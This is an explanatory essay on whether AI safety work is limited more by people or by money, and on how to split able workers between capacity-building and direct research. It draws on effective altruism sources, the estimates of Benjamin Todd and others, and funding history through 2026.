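# Labour, money and the choice between capacity-building and direct AI safety work

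## What is the choice between capacity-building and direct work?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including harm humanity could not recover from. Direct work means doing that work oneself, such as running experiments on AI models, proving theorems about them, or drafting rules for the companies that build them. Capacity-building means recruiting, training, mentoring and organising other people so that the field can do more direct work later. An hour spent on one can't be spent on the other, and the number of people able to do either is limited at any given time.

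Much of the debate about how to divide labour and money comes out of effective altruism. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, describes it as both a research field that looks for the best ways to do good and a practical movement that acts on the findings. Many people in it hold some version of longtermism, which MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, defines (in wording he settled on two years later) as the belief that improving the long-run future is one of the chief moral priorities of the present day. Strong longtermism is the belief that it is the chief priority. Longtermism gives people a reason to worry about AI, because an AI catastrophe that ended civilisation would also prevent future generations from living. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, since a catastrophe in the next decade would harm people alive today.

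Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the funder that recurs. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it began working on AI safety in 2015 and has helped its founding partner, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion across all causes. One of its funds supports work that cuts across global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could harm people worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or an AI disaster. That fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, including grants for field-building, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*.

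Direct work happens in research groups, including safety teams inside AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, university groups, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* estimates that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. 80,000 Hours also publishes guides to careers of this kind and gives free one-to-one advice. Other organisations provide training. BlueDot Impact runs online courses, and MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months of supervised research. According to MATS, trainees in the cohort that starts in January 2027 get housing, food, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing time.

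Several of these organisations share a funder. *Coefficient Giving's Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists MATS and BlueDot among past grantees and gives 80,000 Hours' career advising as an example of the work the programme exists to support. This matters for the evidence because the people who know capacity-building best tend to be paid to do it or to have funded it.

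### A week of each

Technical research on AI safety ranges from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical work involves experiments on existing models, while theoretical work is mostly mathematics and careful argument about future ones. *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, a set of interviews with ten researchers from about 2022, describes how they spend their time. When Alex Turner was doing empirical work, he spent about six hours a day coding, one reading and one or two talking with people. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings on three days a week and tried to keep the other two clear.

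These weeks are part of longer projects. Ethan Perez described spending about a month choosing what to do, one to six months getting experiments to work, and another month on final runs and writing. A project that succeeds therefore takes him three to eight months and ends in a paper. The interviews predate AI coding agents, so the number of hours spent at the keyboard has probably changed.

Each trainee at MATS has a mentor, who is an experienced researcher, and a research manager, who usually does none of the research. By default, the mentor and trainee meet for thirty minutes a week and talk only about the research, according to one manager in *What I like about MATS and research management*. The manager helps with everything else, from goals and career plans to quarrels with colleagues and bad sleep. *About my Job*, by a research manager in London in 2025, describes a half-hour meeting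 with each trainee every week and about an hour of follow-up, spent commenting on drafts and project plans, helping with job and grant applications, and handling logistics.

Daniel Filan, in an account of the job for MATS, takes six trainees as a rough typical load, which would then fill nine hours a week. The rest of the week goes to events, hiring, internal projects and, for senior staff, managing other managers. The London manager, who was senior by then, spent less than half their time on trainees.

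Filan also roughly estimates what the job is worth. Trainees estimate on average that research management lets them get 18% more done during the programme. Across six trainees, that adds up to 108%, so a manager adds about as much as one more trainee would. He calls it plausible but not obvious that the numbers can be taken at face value. Some caution seems right, because the trainees are guessing how they would have fared without help. The estimate also leaves out what trainees do in the years after they leave, which is the main purpose of capacity-building.

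Real jobs mix the two. Every mentor at MATS is a researcher who gives up some research time to teach, and Scott Emmons, another of the ten interviewees, counted advice to undergraduates as part of his ordinary work. Coefficient Giving concedes that the line can be fuzzy. Its capacity-building programme is unlikely to give a university lab general funding for research, but it might pay for a training programme in the same lab. A workable rule is that an hour of work is direct work if it is supposed to help through a finding, and capacity-building if it is supposed to help through a person who will later produce findings.

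### A narrow sense and a broad one

In the narrow sense, "capacity-building" means efforts to get more people working on AI safety and to help them do it well. Some writers use the term much more broadly, to mean improving society's ability to cope with danger. Under this broader definition, a reform that made ministers better at weighing scientific advice would count, even if nobody took up AI safety because of it.

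The two are easy to confuse because funders' descriptions shift between them. Coefficient Giving describes capacity-building as "building society's capacity" to navigate the risks, which sounds broad. But the same page's summary of what it will fund lists more careers devoted to these problems, support for people in those careers, and the sharing of related knowledge. *Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, from before the name change, more plainly describes increasing the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events.

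From here on, "capacity-building" has the narrow sense, also called field-building or movement-building. The two uses of labour can be compared neatly only in this sense, because capacity-building then has workers as both its input and its output. A documentary about AI risk, which Coefficient Giving would also consider funding, counts as capacity-building to the extent that it brings people into the field. Any benefit to public opinion is separate.

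### Which input is scarce?

Labour and money are an organisation's main inputs, and people can supply either. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income is called earning to give, and for years it was a standard recommendation within effective altruism. Whether earning to give is good advice, and whether recruiting is worth the effort, depends on whether a shortage of labour or of money is limiting the work.

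A test by marginal value makes this precise. Suppose that a suitable worker costs an amount *w* a year. Now imagine two changes, one at a time:

- One more suitable person appears who is willing to work for *w*, and the budget stays as it was. Call the extra output *A*.
- The budget grows by *w*, and the pool of candidates stays as it was. Call the extra output *B*.

If *A* is larger than *B*, the organisation or field is labour-constrained (much of the literature uses "talent-constrained"). If *B* is larger, it is funding-constrained. This test compares only the next worker with the next salary. It does not measure how much people or money matter overall, since an organisation without either would produce nothing.

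*EA Forum's Constraints on effective altruism*, an entry in the reference pages of the movement's main discussion site, illustrates the difference with two organisations that both have ten staff and want to grow. The first has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The second has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and has had to turn away several good people. Another $100,000 would only add to the first organisation's bank balance, while one suitable candidate would give it an eleventh member of staff within a month. The second would have to turn away another candidate, but with money for another salary it could hire someone almost at once. It spends less than $100,000 per staff member. If staff at the first cost $100,000 each, it could afford forty more.

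Why does the first organisation not pay more to fill its forty vacant positions? The entry credits Vipul Naik with raising this question in 2014, when he suggested that organisations complaining of a lack of talent may not be offering enough for it. The objection has some force, since it shows at least that a shortage of labour is always a shortage at some wage, and that the test means nothing until *w* is stated.

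But higher pay doesn't always add labour to the field. If the organisation triples its offer and hires an engineer from a bank, the field gains an engineer, but if it hires the same engineer from another AI safety group, the vacancy just moves to that group. An organisation can therefore overcome a labour constraint by spending, but the field as a whole cannot, at least until someone trains more people.

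The two organisations are extreme cases, and the EA Forum entry describes a spectrum between them. A field can be short of both labour and money. A new training programme with three months of cash and no director would gain a good deal from either a donation or a candidate, and the test only ranks the two shortages. The entry also lists coordination and vetting, which is the ability to judge which people and projects deserve support. When vetting is the bottleneck, extra applicants and extra funds both have to wait for the few people who can make those judgements.

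A field can also have many applicants and still lack a particular skill. This often causes confusion and has led some people who popularised the idea of a talent gap to qualify it. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that effective altruists put too much weight on moving money and too little on acquiring skills. 80,000 Hours later added a note at the top of the article, warning that naming the specific skills a problem lacks is much more useful than talking about talent constraints in general.

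In technical AI safety, for example, 80,000 Hours describes a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers but warns applicants on the same page that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. Both can be true. In a hypothetical case, one manager can supervise six junior researchers, and sixty people have applied for six places. A sixty-first applicant adds almost nothing unless they are much better than the rest. A second manager contributes their own work and makes room for six of the people already waiting.

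So the test needs a separate *w* for each skill. A programme that turns out more people with skills the field already has in surplus will mostly lengthen the queue. MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, while one of its own managers calls high-quality mentorship a serious bottleneck. The two statements are consistent only if the scarce talent includes people who can supervise others. MATS also has an interest in saying that talent is scarce, because it trains people.

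### The question in one form

The choice is how to divide a fixed number of able people this year between direct AI safety work and capacity-building, which increases the number available next year. The question is about people because money can be invested and used later, whereas an unused year of work is lost. The best-known case for putting a large share into capacity-building is the multiplier argument that spending a short time bringing an equally able person into the field for a career achieves more than spending that time on direct work.

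Choosing between capacity-building and direct work requires estimates of at least two quantities. The first is the return on capacity-building, which is the number of additional workers that one capacity-builder produces each year. This counterfactual number is hard to estimate because it excludes trainees who would have joined the field anyway. The second is attrition, the share of workers who leave the field, retire or stop sharing its aims each year.

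In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people with 5% annual attrition, 100 people build capacity with a return of 0.5, meaning that each brings in an average of half a new worker a year. The 50 recruits replace the 50 people who leave, so 900 people do direct work each year. If another 100 people switch to capacity-building for one year and then go back, the field loses 100 working years of direct work. It has 50 extra workers the next year, about 47 the year after and 45 the year after that. These recruits make up the loss during their third year, and their work after that is a net gain, provided that they are as good as the people who stopped direct work to find them.

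Three years may be a long time in AI safety, even though it is short in most careers. Informed people differ by decades in their AI timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, such as automating AI research. Someone who thinks only the next two years of safety research will matter should reject the trade in the example, while someone who expects thirty useful years should readily accept it. AI labour also complicates the choice. This is research or other work that AI systems do and that a buyer pays for as computing time. If it becomes good enough to replace human researchers, money saved today could buy labour later without any recruitment.

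## Why can money be saved for later when labour cannot?

The claim that labour cannot be saved comes up in a short exchange from August 2021 under the essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021). The essay uses a small mathematical model to work out how fast donors should spend on AI safety research when the money they hold back can grow in the market. In the model, donors who expect advanced AI sooner should spend faster.

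Within hours, a reader posting as Alex HT asked how this would apply to labour. Alex HT thought that AI safety lacked people much more than money, and that how fast Open Philanthropy spent depended on whether it could find good projects. Alex HT therefore thought an individual could help most by giving Open Philanthropy better projects to fund, and had to choose between direct work and capacity-building.

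Dickens answered at first that the choice between giving now and giving later applies to money but not to labour. A donor can spend now or later, and has more to spend after waiting. People can store labour only by working for money and later using it to hire others, and the hiring may go badly if suitable people are hard to find. So people with labour to give can choose only what to work on.

Alex HT replied that "capacity-building" was meant in the narrow sense. Recruiting looks much like investing, because it uses some of a resource now to have more of it later. Dickens agreed, and said he had not been thinking of recruitment as an investment. He then replaced the dollars in his model with workers. With one set of inputs, the best plan in the model was to do only capacity-building until 2050, though he was not sure he had modelled the problem correctly.

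His first answer was still correct for hours of work, but Alex HT was right about the people who supply them.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the dollars in an account. A flow is an amount per period, such as the hours a team works in a year. Money is a stock, and so is the number of trained researchers. Research hours are a flow. Two lines of bookkeeping show why this matters:

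- money next year = (money now − spending) × (1 + rate of return)
- workers next year = workers now − leavers + recruits

Unspent money carries over to the next year with interest, but unworked hours are lost. If a fund with $100,000 spends nothing for a year and earns 5%, it has $105,000. A researcher who spends 2027 waiting for a better project can offer only one year of work in 2028, the same as if they had worked through 2027.

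People can defer a little of their labour. They can rest in a quiet month and work late in a busy one, and someone who takes a year off at thirty may retire a year later than planned. But overtime has limits, and most people who could work the extra year before retirement could also have worked the year they took off.

Being able to wait is valuable. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* illustrates this with a strategy called "watch then pounce". Suppose the best opportunity today does one unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one appears which does two units, and if none appears, the best available gets 20% worse. A donor willing to wait up to seven years has a 52% chance of catching the better opportunity. Since 0.52 × 2 is 1.04, waiting is slightly better than giving at once, even though opportunities get worse in most years.

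A researcher who copied this strategy by sitting idle could lose seven years of work. The sensible course is to do ordinary work in the meantime and switch if something better turns up, although the hours spent on that work can't be saved for later.

### Four ways to carry labour forward

Anyone who wants this year's labour to help in ten years has to turn it into something that lasts. Dickens mentioned one way to do this, which is to take a well-paid job, save the money and hire someone later. Hiring is the harder part. Rudolf Laine, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that it is surprisingly hard to turn money into top talent, and he gives Blue Origin and SpaceX as an example. Jeff Bezos started Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion, and Elon Musk started SpaceX two years later. SpaceX has done far better, even though Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its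 history and, when Laine wrote, almost as many staff (about 11,000 against 13,000).

Laine gives three reasons why this happens. It usually takes talent to judge talent in the same field, so a rich outsider will often pick the wrong people. Exceptional people are rare, and even fewer have credentials an outsider can rely on. The best people are often attached to a project or a discipline, which makes them hard to hire.

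One pair of companies, chosen after everyone knew the result, can't show how often money fails in this way. Blue Origin hired 11,000 people, so the comparison is evidence about exceptional labour much more than about labour in general. Laine also grants that quantitative trading firms have had considerable success in attracting top British science graduates. Those firms presumably have staff who can recognise a good candidate, and a new donor to AI safety might not. Laine expects the difficulty to go away once AI systems can replace human workers, because anyone with enough computing power could then copy a star researcher.

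Until then, a donor who wants to hire in 2036 depends on other people having trained someone by 2036. One person can convert labour into money and back only because most others don't do the same. If every AI safety researcher left for a bank to save up, the field would have plenty of money and hardly anyone with the experience to use it.

Another route is to build one's own skill. MacAskill points out that hardly anyone objects when an altruistic eighteen-year-old goes to university, even though the student is spending four years preparing to do more good later. This is a counterexample to Dickens's first answer, since the student is choosing between helping now and helping later. But the skill exists only in one person's head, so the field loses all of it if that person leaves. Skills also go out of date. For example, a researcher who spent 2022 learning to write code quickly by hand has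 probably lost part of that advantage to AI coding agents.

Recruiting and training other people spreads the risk. The multiplier argument, as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving makes it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, assumes that the recruit will do direct work for the rest of their life. That assumption is the weakest part of the case for recruiting and training, because many people don't stay in direct work.

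Dickens's earlier essay, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), collects rough evidence on how many people drift away. About 40% of people who had pledged a share of their income through Giving What We Can did not report keeping the pledge, although some may have kept it without reporting. Surveys of effective altruists suggested that around 60% were still involved after four or five years. Among one person's contacts, 45% were still involved after five years. Dickens infers that about 10% of individuals drift away each year, though the last figure works out at nearer 15%. These figures describe donors and members of a movement, and salaried researchers may well stay longer, since leaving would mean changing jobs.

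Recruits can also stay in the field and never do direct work. *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work* complains that a large majority of longtermist effort was going into gathering resources, for example through campus outreach, or into working out what people should do. If each new recruit goes on to recruit others, the field keeps saving labour for later and never uses it.

The remaining route is to produce results that last, such as a method, a dataset or a software tool. These don't depend on their makers staying in the field, and a hundred people can use a tool about as easily as one. But AI models change quickly, and a method that worked on 2022 models may not work on 2026 models. Someone else might also have found the same result a year later, in which case the work only gave the field that result a year sooner.

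Direct work can build capacity even when its findings don't last. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that research aimed at the next few years builds a community that could take up other problems if AI arrives later than expected. A researcher who spends a year on an experiment usually becomes more skilled, and may also teach a junior colleague. The case for separate capacity-building therefore depends on what it adds beyond the capacity that direct work already builds.

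### One researcher-year, ten years on

An example shows how the routes differ. A researcher who could do one year of direct work now uses the year in some other way, and we count the extra work that the field gets as a result in each of the next ten years. The unit is a year of work as good as this researcher's would have been. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, except for one estimate in the first item.

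- Earn and hire: the researcher takes an industry job and puts $150,000 into a fund, which is also what a researcher costs per year. The fund earns 5% a year after inflation. It has a 0.5% chance each year of being lost or diverted, a rate that Dickens's 2020 essay reports for long-lived institutions. When the money goes out in year ten, 70% of it buys suitable work and the rest goes on searching, training and hires that don't work out.
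- Learn: a year of study raises the researcher's output by 10%. The gain fades by 5% a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that the researcher leaves.
- Recruit and train: the year produces half a new worker on average and recruits leave at 5% a year, the same rates as in the earlier field of 1,000 people. Recruits don't recruit anyone themselves.
- Build a tool: the tool saves ten colleagues 3% of their time each in its first year, and loses 20% of its usefulness every year after that.

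| Use of the year | Extra researcher-years in year ten | Total over the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Earn and hire | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Learn | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Recruit and train | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Build a tool | 0.04 | 1.3 |

The ranking depends on the inputs, so it is not evidence about which route is best. If the year of recruiting produced a tenth of a worker instead of half of one, its total would fall to 0.8, less than the year of direct work the researcher gave up. If recruits left at 10% a year, the total would be 3.3.

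The difference in timing is more robust. Only the fund can provide a whole year of work in a chosen year. The other routes produce their benefits gradually, starting almost at once, and most of the benefit has come by year ten. Money is therefore the better choice for someone who knows when the work will matter most, while people and tools are better for someone who doesn't know or who thinks the important years may come soon.

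The table also leaves out the cost of paying recruits. Four researcher-years at $150,000 each come to $600,000, which some donor has to supply. The person who earns can offer a salary in year ten but needs someone to accept it, so each route depends on somebody else having taken the other.

### How well does money keep?

In the example, almost all of the $150,000 survives until year ten because an institution holds it. Suppose the researcher instead keeps it in a personal account, intending to donate it later, and the 10% yearly rate of drift applies to them. The chance that they still want to donate after ten years is about 35%, so the expected result falls from 1.1 researcher-years to 0.4. Even with a 5% return, the expected value of the savings shrinks by about 5.5% a year, slightly faster than the recruits in the example leave the field.

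MacAskill recommends that people who worry they will end up spending their savings on themselves use a donor-advised fund, an account from which money can go only to registered charities. In *Give Later*, Vivalt prefers to give later but would put the money into such a fund now, partly because donors may change their minds. A donor who loses interest in AI safety can still direct the money to another charity, such as an opera house.

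Institutions seem to hold their purpose better than individuals do. Philip Trammell estimated the 0.5% rate from what he called a cursory look at foundations and similar bodies set up to last over the past thousand years. The estimate is tentative, but the rate for individuals is about twenty times higher.

Governments sometimes seize savings. According to Dickens's 2020 essay, two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018. Weighted by market size, that is a rate of about 0.05% a year. Dickens doubles this to 0.1% to allow for seizures from particular people or institutions, and suspects that figure is too high.

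Asset prices are a bigger worry for anyone who has to pay salaries on a particular date. The average return over a long period already includes bad years, but if shares halve in value in 2035, a funder who planned to hire in 2036 can hire only half as many people. Average returns may also fall. MacAskill says the 7% real return on large American companies' shares over the past century is almost certainly more than investors can expect from now on.

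Even so, saved money probably grows. *The case for investing to give later* (2020), by Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity adviser Founders Pledge, finds it plausible that an investor can expect a positive real return after allowing for changes in values and expropriation. At the rates above, a 5% return on money in a well-run institution leaves a little over 4%.

Money can keep its purchasing power and still lose influence. MacAskill has more recently advised large donors to hold most of their money until AI progress speeds up sharply, but *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* objects that other donors' fortunes are in AI companies too. For example, a donor might be able to provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait until their money has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting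 to give will have grown to $1 trillion. This is a loss only to the extent that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding. That share would matter less if there were enough good projects to absorb everyone's money.

According to the same reply, new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and grantmakers need time to learn from their early mistakes. A fund can save money for this work, but not the time it takes. If nobody makes grants in the meantime, the donor may end up with ten times the money but no experienced grantmakers.

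Labour lasts longer than the contrast with money suggests, because a researcher who does a year of research can normally do another. Dickens noticed this while adapting his model, which originally treated any resource put into research as used up. That is true of money, but a researcher can work now and for decades afterwards. Dickens suggested a loss of 3% a year to account for people who retire or quit.

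Leaving people idle is also a poor way to save their labour for later. Most applicants whom the field turns away will find jobs elsewhere, and some of them won't apply again. Those who keep waiting may lose some of their skills.

Hours of labour pass whether or not anyone uses them, but the capacity to supply them lasts from year to year. A field can build up that capacity through training and recruitment, or lose it through attrition and neglect. A fund that can't find a good project this year can keep its money for later, but a field with more able people than good direct projects can't save their hours. It would do better to have the spare people work on training, recruitment or tools than to keep them waiting.

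## How has the balance between money and people changed since 2012?

Since 2012, effective altruism has at times been short of money and at other times short of people. So has AI safety, which gets much of its philanthropic funding from the movement's donors.

Much of this history comes from Benjamin Todd, who helped start 80,000 Hours and led it through the years when people argued most about the balance between money and people. His estimates are rough, but few others tried to make any. He also had a stake in the answer, because 80,000 Hours exists to move people into these careers.

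### From short of money to short of people

In the 2020 podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues), Todd divides the movement's history into three stages. In the first, around 2012, a fair number of people were interested but none had much money. 80,000 Hours paid its first staff about £15,000 a year, so another $100,000 would have covered four salaries.

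The second stage began when Open Philanthropy and other rich donors arrived, and when some people who were earning to give started to fund organisations. Todd wrote his 2015 article on talent gaps during this stage. He thought that money for longtermist work and for building the movement had grown faster than the number of people interested in either, and he expected this to continue. The article listed AI safety, movement-building and international development as areas that lacked people more than money. The main exception was the campaign against factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told Todd that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of keen volunteers but couldn't afford to hire them.

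A reader who compared the article with a later cause-by-cause analysis found that the two seemed to disagree about global poverty and animal advocacy. They agreed about AI safety, where few people had the specialised skills. If the balance between money and people differs by cause, a single verdict on the whole movement is of little use to someone choosing a job. Todd had come to this view by 2020.

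He also mentioned that 80,000 Hours had picked the problems it recommends partly because they lacked people with particular skills. So the finding that those problems were short of people was to some extent a result of how 80,000 Hours chose them.

Todd also made an argument that doesn't depend on how 80,000 Hours chose its problems. Someone determined to work on AI risk can often find a job in a government, a university or an existing foundation, which then pays their salary. The marginal test set out earlier assumed that the field pays each worker's wage. If outsiders pay, one more person can be worth more than one more salary even when the field is poor. The argument applies better to policy and academic research than to a small safety nonprofit, whose staff may have nobody else to pay them for the same work.

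### What leaders said a hire was worth

Between 2017 and 2019, leaders of organisations in the movement answered yearly surveys that 80,000 Hours was involved in. One question asked them to think of a recent hire and say how large a donation would make up for losing that person's work for three years. Typical answers were hundreds of thousands of dollars for junior staff and millions for senior staff. Many readers took this as proof that people were far scarcer than money.

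Todd later gave similar figures of his own in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021). He estimated that finding one more well-suited grantmaker, project leader or originator of big ideas was typically about as valuable as finding one more donor who gives over $3 million a year, and often one who gives over $10 million. For more junior and supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million.

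The survey question had several faults. It covered three years, so anyone comparing an answer with a yearly salary had to divide it by three first. Respondents also didn't have to pay the sums they named. Finally, the question asked about existing staff. An organisation had usually picked them from a large pool and trained them, and losing them would have meant disruption as well as lost work, so the next applicant might be worth much less.

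A high answer could also mean that the organisation had little use for more money. The director of the earlier group with $5 million a year and nobody suitable to hire might refuse $1 million for a junior colleague. A director struggling to meet payroll would probably name a much smaller sum for an equally good colleague. So the answers are some evidence that well-funded organisations valued their staff more than extra donations, but only weak evidence of how much an additional applicant would have added.

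### Good applicants who got no job

Many people read that talent was scarce, then applied for jobs without getting one. In Todd's third stage, which he dated to the couple of years before 2020, a new graduate without special skills may have found it slightly harder to get a job than in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's recruitment of research analysts in 2018 became the standard example. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Todd recalled in the podcast with Koehler and colleagues that Open Philanthropy tried out twelve people for some months and hired five. He concluded that it must still have lacked people who could do the work well from the start, because it had billions of dollars behind it and could easily have paid for a sixth analyst. Many readers concluded instead that it was no longer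 short of talent.

Open Philanthropy may have turned down seven people after a long trial because they weren't good enough, or because nobody had time to train them. Todd said he didn't know the reasons. If the problem was a lack of time for training, Open Philanthropy needed managers more than applicants.

For 2021, he counted about 40 supporting roles that 80,000 Hours had advertised in its top problem areas over two months, which suggests 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 early-career people in the movement wanted such jobs, so most of them could not get one in any given year, even if every job had gone to someone inside the movement.

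Some people said the real bottleneck was vetting, and Todd partly agreed. In 2020 he described a bottleneck in finding out who was interested, working out who could contribute, and training and managing them. In 2021 he said vetting was a bottleneck, particularly for junior and supporting roles.

### Why pay did not rise

The leaders' answers seem hard to reconcile with what their organisations paid, and they make Vipul Naik's question of why employers who lack talent don't offer higher pay more pressing.

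Todd thought people choose better research topics in AI safety when they care deeply about preventing a catastrophe, and a higher salary can't make someone care. Money can pay for fellowships and education that bring in more such people, but these take years. He also thought custom and fixed pay scales hold salaries down, especially at universities. Biomedical researchers told 80,000 Hours that the best scientists often produce far more than their colleagues but are paid about the same, so a laboratory that hires one gets much more work for a similar salary.

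Equal pay within an organisation also makes it expensive to offer a higher salary. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each and an eleventh would join for $200,000. If the organisation has to match that salary for everyone, its wage bill rises from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the new person costs an extra $1.2 million a year. The director could therefore value the hire at $1 million a year and still be right not to make the offer.

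These reasons explain some of the gap. The rest may be exaggeration, since an organisation that really lost a million dollars a year while a post stayed empty would presumably try almost anything to fill it, including paying one person generous bonuses or hiring staff only to train others. Some organisations did run expensive hiring rounds and fellowships, but that is more consistent with a hire being worth somewhat more than their salary than with a hire being worth ten or twenty times as much.

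### Todd's count of July 2021

Todd's July 2021 estimates are the most systematic comparison of the two stocks, although he warned that he had made most of them off the top of his head. He put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion, give or take $10 billion:

- He took Dustin Moskovitz's fortune from Forbes, $25 billion, and assumed that 90% of it would go to good causes. That gave $22.5 billion.
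- He counted $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nearly all of that was the paper wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried.
- He valued the future gifts of other donors to GiveWell, which recommends charities, at $3.3 billion.
- Smaller sources made up the remaining $3.8 billion. Members of Giving What We Can had pledged $2.3 billion, for example, and Todd assumed that 80% of them would drop out.

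He guessed that the 2015 total was about $10 billion and calculated growth of 37% a year over five years. But 2015 to 2021 is six years, which makes the rate 29% a year. Donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the 2021 total.

Counting people was harder. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from October 2021, Todd explained his favourite method, which uses the movement's annual survey of how engaged people are. An analyst estimates the survey's response rate by checking how many people in a group of known size, such as the staff of one organisation, filled it in. In 2019 about 900 people described themselves as highly engaged and the estimated response rate was 40%, which implies a total of about 2,300. A looser definition gave an estimate of 6,500 active members in 2019, with a 90% range from 4,700 to 10,000.

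Todd estimated that active membership grew by about 14% in 2020, to 7,400. The evidence for this growth is weak, because about as many survey respondents as before said they were highly engaged, and the increase came from a lower estimate of the response rate. Several other methods he tried gave growth of between zero and 30%, and he accepted that the movement might not have grown at all that year.

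He also estimated, very uncertainly, that 3% of highly engaged people leave each year. At that rate, he said, their number would level off at around 10,000 if recruitment stayed constant, which implies about 300 recruits a year. If 10% left each year, as Dickens inferred from looser evidence, the same recruitment would sustain only 3,000 people, so the total depends as much on retention as on recruitment.

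To compare the two stocks, Todd assumed that donors would employ 30% of the people at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their money a year indefinitely. He called the numbers semi-made-up. The last column below repeats his calculation without FTX.

| | 2015 | July 2021 | July 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million | $600 million |
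| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Income left over | $125 million | $775 million | $375 million |

Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and concluded that money had increased its lead over people. In proportional terms, that conclusion depends on including FTX. Without FTX, money and people both roughly tripled. The surplus in dollars still grew, but by less than half as much as it did with FTX included.

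By October Todd regretted the phrase. He told his audience that "talent constraints" had made it sound easy to get a job and "funding overhang" had made it sound easy to get funding, when neither was. Funders had a lot of money for projects that met a very high standard and gave nothing to most others. In global health, for instance, a project had to be roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell rated about fifteen times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households.

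### The FTX collapse

Todd warned in July 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that its founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down the price. At the time, they were giving away only a few million dollars a year. They started giving on a large scale in 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November. Facebook's parent company, the source of most of Moskovitz's fortune, also lost well over half its market value that year.

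One participant recalled that FTX money had perhaps doubled AI safety funding, and that many people left well-paid jobs to start new organisations. A few months later the money was gone, funding was back to its old level, and many more people were competing for it. Funders could be much choosier than before. The same person tentatively guessed that the number of people who had made costly career changes they would not otherwise have made might be in the hundreds.

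The last column of the table shows that the movement still had a surplus on paper. But a new group that had relied on an FTX grant to hire six people was short of money, and another applicant would not have helped it. Money is normally easier to save for later than labour, yet most of the people were still available a year after FTX collapsed, even though the money was gone.

Cameron Meyer Shorb of the research charity Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, KSL). AI safety groups had made little progress on this by early 2025. Todd estimated then that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about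 80% of their budget from this source.

### What funders have actually granted

By 2026 the sums under discussion had become so large that it matters whether the money is pledged, liquid or granted. Pledged money has only been promised, liquid money is cash or shares that the owner can sell, and granted money has gone to somebody who can pay salaries with it.

Coefficient Giving is the largest source of grant money for AI safety. Its technical AI safety team granted about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while tripling its staff. One of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had no time to assess some good projects in 2024, which supports the old complaint about vetting. But the judgement comes from inside the team, and nobody yet knows how the 2025 projects will turn out.

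According to KSL, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014. Coefficient Giving itself announced a figure of over $4 billion in November 2025, so the two totals probably count different things. Most of the money has gone to causes other than AI. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who writes about AI safety, estimates that AI safety nonprofits together spend roughly $1 billion a year.

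### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's owners have promised

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the company's restructuring in October 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Ransohoff (2026) calculated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that it was worth about $220 billion seven months later. The foundation holds this wealth as shares in one company, and the value of those shares does not indicate how much money will go to AI safety.

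Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, argued that hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable money would soon become liquid. She estimated that AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that AI money will change less than people expect.

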